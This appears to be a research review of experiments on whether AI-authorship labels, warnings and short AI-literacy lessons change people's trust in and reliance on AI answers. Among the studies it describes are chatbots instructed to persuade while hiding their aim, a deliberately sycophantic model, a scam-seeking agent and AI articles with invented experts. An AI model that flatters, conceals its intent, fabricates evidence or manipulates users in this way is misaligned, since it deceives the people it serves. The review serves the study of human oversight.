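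Knowing whether a human or an AI wrote a text can help a reader judge whether it is correct if the reader sees both kinds and one source makes more mistakes. Suppose that 50 of 100 texts are AI-written, and that 15 of these are wrong compared with 5 of the human ones. AI authorship then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 for error and raises the chance that a text is wrong from 20% to 30%. But a reader who rejected every AI text and accepted every human one would catch 15 of the 20 wrong texts and throw out 35 of the 80 correct ones. That reader would judge 60 texts correctly, compared with 80 for a reader who accepted everything. The AI may also be the more accurate source, as it was when Jones and colleagues' human and AI advisers argued for correct answers.

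Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested how people use information about authorship when judging true and false claims. Their two experiments had 4,976 participants in the United States and Britain. In the first, people saw 16 headlines, half of them true, in either the original wording or a version by ChatGPT. Participants who saw no labels rated true headlines 1.32 points more accurate than false ones on a six-point scale. An "AI-generated" label lowered the rated accuracy of the ChatGPT versions by 0.21 points, with similar drops for true and false headlines.

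The label therefore made people less likely to believe headlines in general, but no better at telling true ones from false ones. Human-written headlines mislabelled as AI-generated also lost credibility. Participants seem to have assumed that a labelled article was written entirely by AI. In the second experiment, the label had no significant effect on people who had read that AI only polished the text or wrote a first draft.

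### Labels and persuasion

People can find a text less accurate and still be persuaded by it. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults a mock BBC article on universal basic income, with or without a note that ChatGPT had generated it. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 4.1% of the scale but did not significantly change support for the policy.

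Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message on one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), so any reduction was probably less than a fifth of the message's effect. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was.

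Disbelief can't explain this result, because 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. Most of them probably also learned something from the label, since only 31% of the group without one thought that AI had written the message. The wording may have mattered, though, because "expert AI" is a flattering description and a plainer label might have made the message less persuasive. The researchers had also corrected the messages' factual errors beforehand and chosen topics on which few people have firm views. Older participants did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

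An AI label adds even less in a conversation with a chatbot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Opinions moved by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one, and the results ruled out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. At least 98% of participants in every group knew that they had talked to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Telling people what the chatbot was trying to do had a much larger effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a plain AI label also did not change how people saw a flattering chatbot. Labels that warned of sycophancy lowered trust a little but had limited effect on the chatbot's influence.

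The first three of these experiments, like Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, used policy questions with no agreed correct answer, so the results are only about influence.

### What an overseer could take from this research

The clues that text is machine-written are of little use for judging its arguments. An overseer who learned to treat the word "testament" or a list of three as a warning would become warier of AI answers in general, including correct ones. At best, knowing that AI text is often pleasant to read might stop someone from mistaking an easy style for a careful argument, but none of these studies tested that.

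The way people learned is more promising. For each of 17 pairs of human and AI texts, participants made a judgement, stated their confidence and then saw the answer. Over the course of the exercise, many of them stopped trusting rules that did not work, and Milička and colleagues did not have to know in advance which false beliefs they held. A trainer could run the same exercise with correct and wrong AI answers, preferably shown one at a time, since overseers seldom see two answers side by side and know that one is correct and the other wrong.

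Sessions may need to be short. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl found that people's judgements of news passages improved over the first 15 to 20 items and got worse after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". Machines had written about 98% of the passages, so the finding is weak evidence about other material, but an overseer who rejects more answers as they tire would reject some correct ones.

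Feedback can only teach people to spot a difference they can see. Automatic detectors work, which shows that human and AI texts differ in style, so people had a difference to learn through practice. Feedback alone has helped much less where the signs are weak, as in lie detection. Telling wrong AI answers from correct ones probably falls between these cases, depending on whether the error is visible in the answer itself.

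## Does a warning that an AI may mislead reduce its influence?

Forewarning means telling people in advance that someone will try to persuade or mislead them, whereas a label that identifies an AI as the author doesn't indicate what the AI is trying to do. Experiments on forewarning people about AI seem to conflict. In some, a warning roughly halved a chatbot's effect on people's opinions. In others, people who had read a warning thought less of the AI but apparently still followed it.

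### Why a warning might work

Psychologists studied forewarning long before chatbots existed. In 1994, Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published the persuasion knowledge model, which describes how people cope with attempts to persuade them. People resist persuasion more when they recognize the tactic. For example, a customer who sees a salesperson's compliment as part of the sale has a reason to discount it. Recognition also prompts counterarguing, or looking for flaws in the argument and recalling facts that contradict it.

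In 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn published two meta-analyses of experiments on forewarning. Orchinik and Rand (2026) cite these meta-analyses in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* for the principle that people resist persuasion more when they recognize the intent to persuade.

The theory also suggests when a warning will fail. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite evidence that a disclosure changes people's responses only if it reveals something about intent that they did not already know. People also need knowledge to counterargue, so a warning alone would not help a non-expert answer the AI's argument about supersonic flight.

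### Warnings about political persuasion

Orchinik and Rand gave participants a four-sentence warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. This was much less AI literacy training than people get from exercises like the one in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), where they play the part of a model in training.

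The 3,208 participants, all in the United States, then had a conversation with an AI that tried to change their minds. In one study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each participant's starting position, but for people near the middle of the scale, the researchers chose its side at random.

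Across both studies, the warning reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The absolute effect was small, at 2.06 points on a 100-point scale (0.73 to 3.40). This is about a quarter of the average 8.42-point change in the unwarned groups, rather than the roughly half that the percentage suggests, because the AI moved people much further on some issues than on others and the averages weight those issues differently.

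The 8.42 points may also include some change that the AI didn't cause. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one when asked again, and the AI usually pushed them toward a milder rating too. This drift affects warned and unwarned people alike, so the comparison between them is still fair. But if part of the 8.42 points is drift, the percentage is too low, because the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion.

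Some people in the Grok study also learned which answer the researchers had instructed the AI to argue for. Their opinions moved 3.50 points less than those of unwarned people, compared with 3.23 points less for people who saw only the general warning. The difference between the two warnings was not significant. Perhaps naming the AI's side added little because the AI's first message would usually reveal it. But each estimate has a margin of error of more than three points, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

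General trust in generative AI fell by 0.83 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning protected people against political persuasion specifically. That reading is reasonable, but a person can still trust AI in general while discounting everything a particular chatbot argues, including its good points. The researchers acknowledge that the questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, that the warning might work differently on factual beliefs, and that they did not test beneficial persuasion. Their experiment, like most of the labelling experiments, measured only influence.

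Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment with British adults tested a plain AI label, which had no effect, and a much more detailed disclosure. Before the conversation, 497 people saw a card explaining that the chatbot was "instructed to change your opinion". The card named the policy the chatbot would promote, quoted its actual instructions and said that it was supposed to hide its aim. A banner repeated the main point throughout the chat. These people's opinions moved by 6.3 points, about half as much as the opinions of people who saw only the AI label. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policy issues.

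Afterwards, these participants reported being more aware that someone had tried to persuade them and counterarguing more (by about half a point on a seven-point scale), which fits the persuasion knowledge model. They were not significantly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people without any disclosure, so they had not simply stopped engaging. But they answered these questions after giving their final opinions, so the study can't establish that counterarguing caused the resistance. It also can't separate the effect of the stated aim from that of the quoted instructions. People who had read those instructions still moved 6.3 points towards the chatbot's position.

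Since August 2026, European Union law has required providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that regulators should also require disclosure of what the AI is trying to do.

### Warnings about flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that talking with a sycophantic AI can make people less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Some of the same researchers then tested whether warning labels prevent this, in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behavior as reasonable and justified.

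Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a fourth saw none. One group's banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. Another group saw the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The third group saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

Both sycophancy warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure, and its perceived objectivity, by 0.11. People's belief that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 with the shorter warning and 0.09 with the longer one, but neither change was significant. Willingness to apologize or make amends barely changed. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues conclude that such warnings may give people a false sense of protection.

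The contrast between perception and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. People's belief that they were right fell by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.11 fall in perceived objectivity, though only one of these falls is statistically significant. The researchers had also decided in advance to rule out a meaningful benefit only if the confidence interval excluded effects of 0.15, which they considered large enough to matter. For belief in being right, the intervals for the two sycophancy warnings extend to 0.19 and 0.20. Among these two warnings' effects on influence, the researchers could rule out a meaningful benefit only for the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends.

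Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering model, so the results don't show how much the flattery influenced them. If flattery had strengthened people's belief that they were right by 0.2 standard deviations, a warning that halved this influence would have lowered the belief by 0.1, which is well within the intervals.

Other work on sycophancy supports the pessimistic reading more strongly. In Ye, Kraut and Rathje's pooled results from 2026, the AI's perceived objectivity fell clearly (g = −0.23), but attitude change barely differed (g = −0.04). Marvel and Ju (2026), cited by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions.

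A simulation suggests that a warning might not be enough even for people who reason perfectly. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) modeled users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. These users could still become dangerously confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot that validated them. According to The AI Corner, neither warning the users nor preventing the chatbot from making things up eliminated the risk. The warning may still have reduced it, however, and the simulation shows what is possible in principle, not how often it happens to people.

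### Warnings about AI as a source

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested whether warnings reduce the influence of a misleading article rather than a chatbot. The article, mostly written by ChatGPT, defended trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. The study's two experiments had 1,223 American participants in total. The article was one-sided in the first experiment, and in the second it also contained invented evidence, such as a nonexistent professor's finding that tax incentives for startups had raised innovation and patent filings by 30%.

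Some participants first read a passage explaining why AI-generated information can be biased or false. The version in the second experiment warned that AI tools can invent statistics, quotations and experts. Spearing and colleagues call this inoculation, but it was closer to a forewarning because the passage did not refute any of the article's arguments. After reading the article, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory, such as the claim that lower taxes on corporations and high earners would benefit all of society.

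The warning lowered trust in AI-generated information by roughly 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments, but it did not significantly reduce the article's effect on people's reasoning in either one. Judging by the paper's test statistics, the warning removed about 11% of the article's influence in the first experiment and 30% in the second. With about 100 people per group, the margins of error are wide enough that the warning could have halved that influence. A Bayesian analysis of the first experiment favored no effect of the warning by nearly six to one, but the same analysis of the second supported an effect and no effect almost equally.

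A disclaimer after the article had no detectable effect on trust or reasoning. It used ChatGPT's standard wording, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

In the second experiment, some participants instead read a 77-word correction after the article. They learned that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading and that critics say the policy mainly benefits the wealthy and creates few jobs. The correction significantly reduced the article's influence, by about 43%. The warning and correction together reduced it by about three-quarters, and the answers of people who received both no longer differed significantly from those of people who had never read the misleading arguments.

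The difference between the correction and the warning was not significant, so these results do not establish that a correction works better. Spearing and colleagues plausibly suggest that the warning might have been weak on its own because participants, though more skeptical of AI, did not know enough economics to find the flaws. The correction supplied some of that knowledge, but overseers seldom have one available. The study also can't show whether the warning would have made people reject accurate arguments, because all the AI-written arguments in the experiment were misleading.

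### How much do the results disagree?

The results disagree less when they are put on a common scale, so the table gives each reduction in influence in standard deviations. The figure for Orchinik and Rand is a rough conversion that assumes their participants' opinions varied as much as those in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

| Experiment | People compared | Change in views of AI | Reduction in influence | Significant reduction? |
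|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand, warnings about persuasion | 3,208 | Trust barely changed | about 0.08 | Yes |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, aim and instructions | 991 | Chatbot seemed colder and more manipulative | 0.25 | Yes |
| Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, sycophancy warnings | about 1,300 for each warning | Trust and perceived objectivity fell | 0.08 and 0.09 | No |
| Spearing and colleagues, first experiment | about 200 | Trust fell | about 0.07 | No |
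| Spearing and colleagues, second experiment | about 200 | Trust fell | 0.25 | No |

The supposedly ineffective sycophancy warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by about as much as Orchinik and Rand's successful warning reduced opinion change. Spearing and colleagues' second experiment produced the same estimate as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's, but with a fifth as many participants. Some of the apparent conflict between studies therefore comes from differences in sample size and in whether researchers report an effect in points or as a share of the AI's influence.

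Some of these results conflict. Disclosing the chatbot's aim and instructions had a larger effect than the confidence intervals in the sycophancy experiment allow. Ye, Kraut and Rathje's near-zero result for attitude change is also hard to reconcile with a warning that halves influence, unless there was little influence to begin with.

### What could explain the remaining differences?

Flattery may keep its influence despite warnings because it gives people nothing to argue against. A warned person can look for holes in a chatbot's case for higher taxes, but there is no argument to examine when the chatbot calls that person reasonable. The banner's wording was also most useful to people who already suspected they were wrong. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest that flattery works by making people feel understood and cared for, and their warnings didn't change that feeling. They also cite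 research in which flattery still affected people's behavior even when they recognized it as insincere.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure had less effect on people who already supported the policy, as it should have if warnings work only on people who disagree with the AI. That explanation may still hold for flattery about oneself, because agreeing with a person's view of tax policy is different from approving of how they treated a friend. But Marvel and Ju's labels failed in political discussions too, which suggests, if that result holds up, that the subject matters less than the flattery.

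Persuasion is also harder to resist when people can't see it. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices solved problems with chatbots that differed in how sycophantic they were, and half reported no difference between them. Many participants noticed that the responses differed but thought this was because of how they had phrased their questions. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, earlier experiments by Rathje and colleagues also pointed to a "blindness" to sycophantic AI. A political chatbot, by contrast, argues openly for a position even when its instructions are secret.

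Invisibility can't explain everything, because the sycophancy warnings described the problem and people became more skeptical of the chatbot. But they still had to work out how much flattery had affected the advice they got, just as readers of the economics article had to work out which of its experts were invented.

A warning's effect may also depend on whether people are judging opinions or facts, but the experiments barely test this. On a contested political question, a person can resist the AI by giving its arguments less weight, but to reject false factual claims while accepting true ones, they need some way to tell them apart. Even Spearing and colleagues, who used an article containing false claims, measured agreement with statements that are partly matters of opinion.

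Warning people about an AI's intentions is also difficult because facts can change minds without any persuasive intent for people to recognize. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that challenged conspiracy theories with facts and counterarguments, but was not instructed to persuade, reduced belief in them by 11.6 points, about as much as a chatbot instructed to persuade. A version that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments was about seven points less effective. An overseer who looked only for a hidden motive would also miss honest mistakes, which Orchinik and Rand's general warning did mention.

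The warnings also differed in timing. Both political experiments showed the warning before the conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr kept their card on screen for at least ten seconds. The sycophancy warning was only a banner, which people might have ignored, although its effect on trust shows that some noticed it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's plain AI label used the same kind of card and banner but had no effect, so placement alone was not enough. Spearing and colleagues' passage also came first and had no significant effect on its own. None of these studies gave people the same warning at different times, so they can't show whether timing matters.

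### Trust and influence can change separately

Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced influence with little change in trust. Spearing and colleagues' passage and the sycophancy warnings lowered trust without a significant change in influence. The trust measures differed, since Orchinik and Rand asked about generative AI in general, while Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked about the chatbot people had just used. But the pattern matches Jones and colleagues' finding that people may follow an adviser they consider unreliable.

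Spearing and colleagues note that someone who distrusts AI may still accept an AI-written claim that fits what they already believe. Someone who trusts AI in general may also find a particular argument weak. A trainer who judged warnings by a trust questionnaire would have discarded Orchinik and Rand's warning, even though it reduced influence, and might have kept the sycophancy banner, whose effect on influence is unproven.

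Reducing an AI's influence does not always improve people's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which advice from a measurably sycophantic model still improved people's accuracy on decisions that had a correct answer. If a warning had made people discount all of that advice, they would have gotten fewer of those decisions right.

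## Do people who have been warned or taught still accept correct AI answers?

In most experiments on warnings, the AI argued for one side of an open question or gave people wrong information, so any fall in its influence looked like a success. Orchinik and Rand, for instance, did not test their warning with an AI whose advice would have helped people. To find out whether caution also does harm, researchers have to test it with an AI that is right, or whose request is legitimate, at least some of the time. The few who have done so got very different results.

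### Warnings about a truthful AI

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), the AI always argued for the correct view. The participants were 2,144 Americans who each held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Each person discussed one of these beliefs with GPT-4.1 for three rounds. The researchers told the model to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to invent evidence.

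Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank screen. Another quarter read a non-partisan message, which said that AI systems may be biased despite their developers' efforts and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. A third quarter read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The last quarter read the same claim about the training data, and also read about the politics of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans in this group learned that he had donated $200,000 towards Joe Biden's re-election and saw him pictured with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats learned that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and saw him pictured with Trump.

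Without a warning, the AI reduced people's agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the longer partisan warning, it reduced agreement by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller effect (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The shorter warning cut the effect by 23%. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those given the longer warning.

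The longer warning reduced the AI's influence by about 0.22 standard deviations, close to the 0.25 that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr achieved by disclosing a chatbot's hidden aim. Researchers who measured only influence would conclude that both warnings protected people.

The non-partisan message reduced the AI's effect by only about 2%, though the margin of error includes a reduction of up to about a sixth. This message is the closest of the three to the disclaimers that chatbots usually carry, so a mild general caution may only slightly reduce people's acceptance of correct AI answers. This result doesn't show whether the message helps people resist wrong arguments, because the AI gave them none.

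People who read the longer partisan warning wrote more in the conversation and argued more. The transcripts showed little sign that they simply dismissed the AI. In this case, people were arguing to defend mistaken beliefs against correct arguments.

The partisan warnings also did not identify which answers were wrong. DiGiuseppe and Robison described the same model as left-leaning to Republicans and right-leaning to Democrats, and the effect did not differ significantly between the two parties. Nor did it depend on people's self-reported knowledge of the topic or their prior trust in AI. All the statements about Altman were true and the photographs were genuine, so someone could get the public to ignore a correct answer without lying.

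People's general trust in AI chatbots fell by only 0.10 standard deviations, even though they resisted truthful arguments. This weakens Orchinik and Rand's inference that their warning protected people against political persuasion in particular, which they based on a similarly small change in trust.

"Correct" has a looser meaning here than in a test with puzzles. The researchers used the model to determine what economists agree on, and some of the statements mix fact with values, such as one in favor of buying American products. The partisan warning had an effect near zero on two of the six topics, but the groups were too small to show whether the effect really differed by topic.

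### Telling people to stay skeptical

A warning is more likely to prove useful if some of the advice is wrong. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), about 20% of the advice was wrong. Across four small experiments, 131 people sorted 216 images alone and later sorted images of the same kind with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some people had to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones, and others sorted geometric shapes by a rule they had to work out from examples. The suggestions were right about 90% of the time at first, then 75%, 60% and 45%, and finally 90% again.

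All participants learned that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. The researchers also told one group that human intuition is a useful guide to such errors and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

Peters and Scharlau used d' to measure how well people told the two kinds of image apart, not how well they told wrong advice from correct advice. On average, d' was 0.95 without advice and 1.83 with it. The improvement was 0.85 for people given the skeptical instruction and 0.89 for the others. When the advice was correct, d' rose by 1.4 in the skeptical group and 1.5 in the other, a small but statistically reliable difference. When the advice was wrong, d' fell by 0.64 in the skeptical group and 0.68 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the instruction reduced over-reliance slightly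 at most and increased under-reliance.

Judging by the raw acceptance rates, the instruction to be skeptical appears to have had little effect. Participants who received it accepted 44.2% of the wrong suggestions and 85.1% of the correct ones, compared with 46.0% and 85.9% in the other group. Their ability to tell wrong advice from correct advice was also similar (d' was 1.19 with the instruction and 1.17 without it). A Bayesian comparison of overall acceptance favored no difference by about 14 to 1. Only one of the four experiments showed the expected benefit, and another that used the same shapes showed the reverse.

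Both groups classified about 79% of the images correctly. They would have scored about as well by accepting every suggestion, because the supposed AI was right about 80% of the time. Participants caught some of its errors but rejected a similar number of correct suggestions.

Participants noticed when the advice got worse and trusted the AI less, whether or not they had received the instruction. But those who trusted the AI more were not better at using it. They gained more from correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from wrong advice (−0.39), which would fit with trust being mostly a general readiness to accept advice.

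A few sentences of instruction at the start of a long session may be too weak to change people's habits. Peters and Scharlau point out that their instruction resembles a chatbot disclaimer, and that a disclaimer that stayed in view throughout did reduce over-reliance in a 2024 experiment by Bo and colleagues.

### Warnings about errors that people could see

Warnings worked better in Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Participants in three experiments pretended to be clinicians and classified pictures of fictional tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. They first practiced until they could do this. An AI then suggested a classification for each of 60 samples. It was always wrong about one type of sample, for example those with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and always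 right about the rest, so 16.7% of its suggestions were wrong. The researchers then switched the AI off, and participants classified 25 more samples alone.

In the first experiment, some people read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and others read that 80% were correct. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems are fallible and may be biased. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample that the AI always got wrong. When the AI was on, making this error meant accepting its wrong suggestion.

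| Experiment | Message about the AI | Errors while the AI advised | Errors after its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | None | 29% | 19% |
| | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | None | about 30% | about 28% |
| | General warning | 17% | about 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | None | 35% | 24% |
| | General warning | 32% | 15% |
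| | General warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

It is uncertain whether the messages helped while the AI was advising. In the first experiment, people told that 20% of the advice was wrong did significantly better than people given no message, but only in the second half of the AI's 60 suggestions. The paper recommends stating an AI's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not statistically significant. The general warning had a significant effect in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, warned people accepted almost as many wrong suggestions as unwarned people. The difference was three percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so the two experiments may not conflict.

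Most of the harm from the AI's help remained even when people were warned. In the third experiment, warned people misclassified 32% of these samples, compared with 4% for people who had never had the AI's help.

Some people kept making the AI's mistake after the AI was gone. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning protected people from this in the third experiment, because only unwarned people differed significantly from people who had worked alone. That does not establish a difference between warned and unwarned people, and the direct comparison was not significant. The claim is more plausible because the warned group copied the AI less in all three experiments. However, this benefit concerns people's own later judgements, not their decisions about whether to accept an answer.

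The warnings made people reject correct advice only slightly more often, if at all. The fairest comparison uses samples that the AI got right and whose colors were as evenly balanced as in the samples it got wrong, but with the other color in the majority. In the first experiment, people rejected the AI's advice on 7% of these samples after learning about the 20% error rate and on 5% with no message. In the second, both groups rejected about 6%. In the third, people rejected 5% with a warning and 3% without. On samples with a clearer majority, almost nobody in any group rejected correct advice.

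The task was easy, which helps to explain this. In earlier experiments of the same kind, people working alone misclassified no more than 6% of the samples, so a warned participant could catch the AI's errors just by looking at the picture. Once the AI was off, the researchers also showed samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which participants could not classify by looking. In the second experiment, people who had read the warning classified 59% of these samples in line with the AI's earlier bias, compared with 66% for people who had not read it. The difference was not significant.

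Knowing roughly how often the AI had been wrong was also not enough to make people reject its wrong suggestions. In the first experiment, people who received no message estimated that 22% of its advice had been wrong. Their estimate was closer to the truth than those of the other two groups, but they accepted the most wrong suggestions.

Vicente and Matute advise caution, citing an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

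### A lesson about ChatGPT

Teaching people how an AI works might give them better grounds for judging it than a warning does. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tried this with 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Nineteen read a lesson, about four minutes long, that explained how ChatGPT predicts the next piece of text from statistical patterns, how it can go wrong, and how to write good prompts. It included screenshots of ChatGPT making things up. The other 17 read only a short, general introduction.

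The students then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with a solution by ChatGPT, and either used its answer or chose from four others. Four of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The puzzles came from a competition for 13- and 14-year-olds, so these students knew enough mathematics to check the solutions, and some errors were obvious. In one solution, ChatGPT concluded that an object weighed minus 200 grams, but 19 of the 36 students used its answer.

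Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, but the difference was not significant. They rejected significantly more of the correct answers (36.8%, compared with 19.1%). Based on the group averages, d', which measures how well students told correct answers from wrong ones, was about 0.37 with the lesson and 0.73 without it. Their tendency to accept answers, c, was about 0.15 with the lesson and 0.51 without it. Taken at face value, these results mean that the lesson made students less inclined to accept answers and also worse at telling which ones to reject.

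At these rates, if half of 100 answers were wrong, students who had read the lesson would judge about 57 correctly, compared with 62 or 63 for the control group. If only 20 were wrong, which is closer to ordinary use, they would judge about 61 correctly, compared with 74 for the control group.

But 36 students can settle very little. The rise in under-reliance comes down to 28 rejections out of 76 in one group and 13 out of 68 in the other. The lesson could have lowered over-reliance by as much as 27 percentage points or raised it by 13, and it could have raised under-reliance by anything from 2 to 33 points. The fall in d' is well within what chance could produce. The researchers also left out five students who had skimmed the lesson, so the students who remained in that group may have been more diligent than the control group from the start. (The published p-value for over-reliance, 0.236,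 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test, like the one for under-reliance, gives about 0.47.)

Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply put students off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should have reduced over-reliance too. But aversion may have had that effect, since over-reliance was seven points lower after the lesson and the study was too small to detect a change of that size.

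Students who took longer over an answer were more likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong. Time spent had a correlation of −0.41 with accepting wrong answers and 0.35 with rejecting correct ones, so these results don't show that slow, careful thinking helped students tell the two apart. The extra time may not have caused the rejections, since students who were already suspicious probably spent longer looking for a mistake.

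Students who read the lesson reported learning more than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more about its limitations. They may already have known that it makes mistakes. If so, the part of the lesson meant to help them repeated what they knew, and nothing in the lesson would have shown them which of the eight solutions were wrong.

### Earlier lessons that seemed to work

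Two earlier studies that Puppart and Aru cite had found the opposite. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel found that giving people a five-minute text on AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Suspicion alone cannot reduce both, so if the result holds up, their readers became more discerning.

The two results on over-reliance are compatible, because the Estonian study does not rule out a large reduction. But under-reliance rose in one study and fell in the other. Puppart and Aru suggest that this may be because people trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems in earlier experiments, or because earlier participants were mostly university students. With so few participants, chance is at least as likely an explanation. In another school study, Clerc et al. (2026) report that pupils evaluated good AI answers better after a two-hour workshop, which took far longer than reading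 either text.

Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) tested a narrower lesson. People read a short caution that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data, and over-reliance fell significantly. Greater suspicion of all the AI's advice could explain the drop, but the caution also covered when mistakes are more likely, unlike a general reminder that AI makes mistakes. People who can recognize unfamiliar cases can become more suspicious of advice on those cases and keep accepting it on others. In the terms used earlier for AI arguments, unfamiliarity is then a sign with a likelihood ratio above 1.

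That advice is harder to apply to a chatbot. Someone using a model to classify photographs may notice that a new batch looks different. Chatbot users seldom know what text the model was trained on, so they can only guess whether a question about supersonic flight resembles that text.

### A charity, a scam and a hotel

People also have to decide whether to do what an AI asks. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people play the role of a language model being trained. They choose the next word in a sentence, copy example answers, and then pick whichever of two answers would earn the higher reward. They also learn how a model picks up stereotypes and how it uses emotional appeals and personal details to persuade. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

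Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three AI agents. One asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children. Another tried to get money from the participant by any means and for no particular cause, as a scammer might. The third helped people choose a hotel in New York and promoted some hotels as "featured". No real money changed hands, but the researchers asked participants to act as if it did.

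The tutorial lowered people's odds of being persuaded by 42%, after adjustment for differences in their backgrounds (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.96).

| Agent | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the tutorial | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity appeal | 75.9% | 69.2% | 0.63 |
| Scam | 32.4% | 26.2% | 0.68 |
| Featured hotel | 60.0% | 44.7% | 0.52 |

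Acceptance fell least for the scam and most for the hotel, though none of the three reductions was significant on its own. If refusing the scam counts as a hit and refusing the charity as a false alarm, sensitivity (d') is nearly the same after the video (1.16) and the tutorial (1.14), while response bias (c) shifts toward refusing, from 0.12 to −0.07. Counting the hotel as legitimate too gives a d' of about 0.94 after the video and 0.83 after the tutorial. The researchers concede that the tutorial may have made people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether manipulative or legitimate.

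They also see signs that the tutorial made people more selective. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity ($71.81 on average, compared with $62.54) and less to the scammer ($43.18, compared with $60.82). When people who paid nothing are included, the average donation rose slightly, from about $47 to $50, while the average loss to the scam fell from about $20 to $11. But only 11 people in each group paid the scammer, and chance could explain both differences in payments, so these figures don't reliably show that the tutorial did more than make people reluctant to pay anyone.

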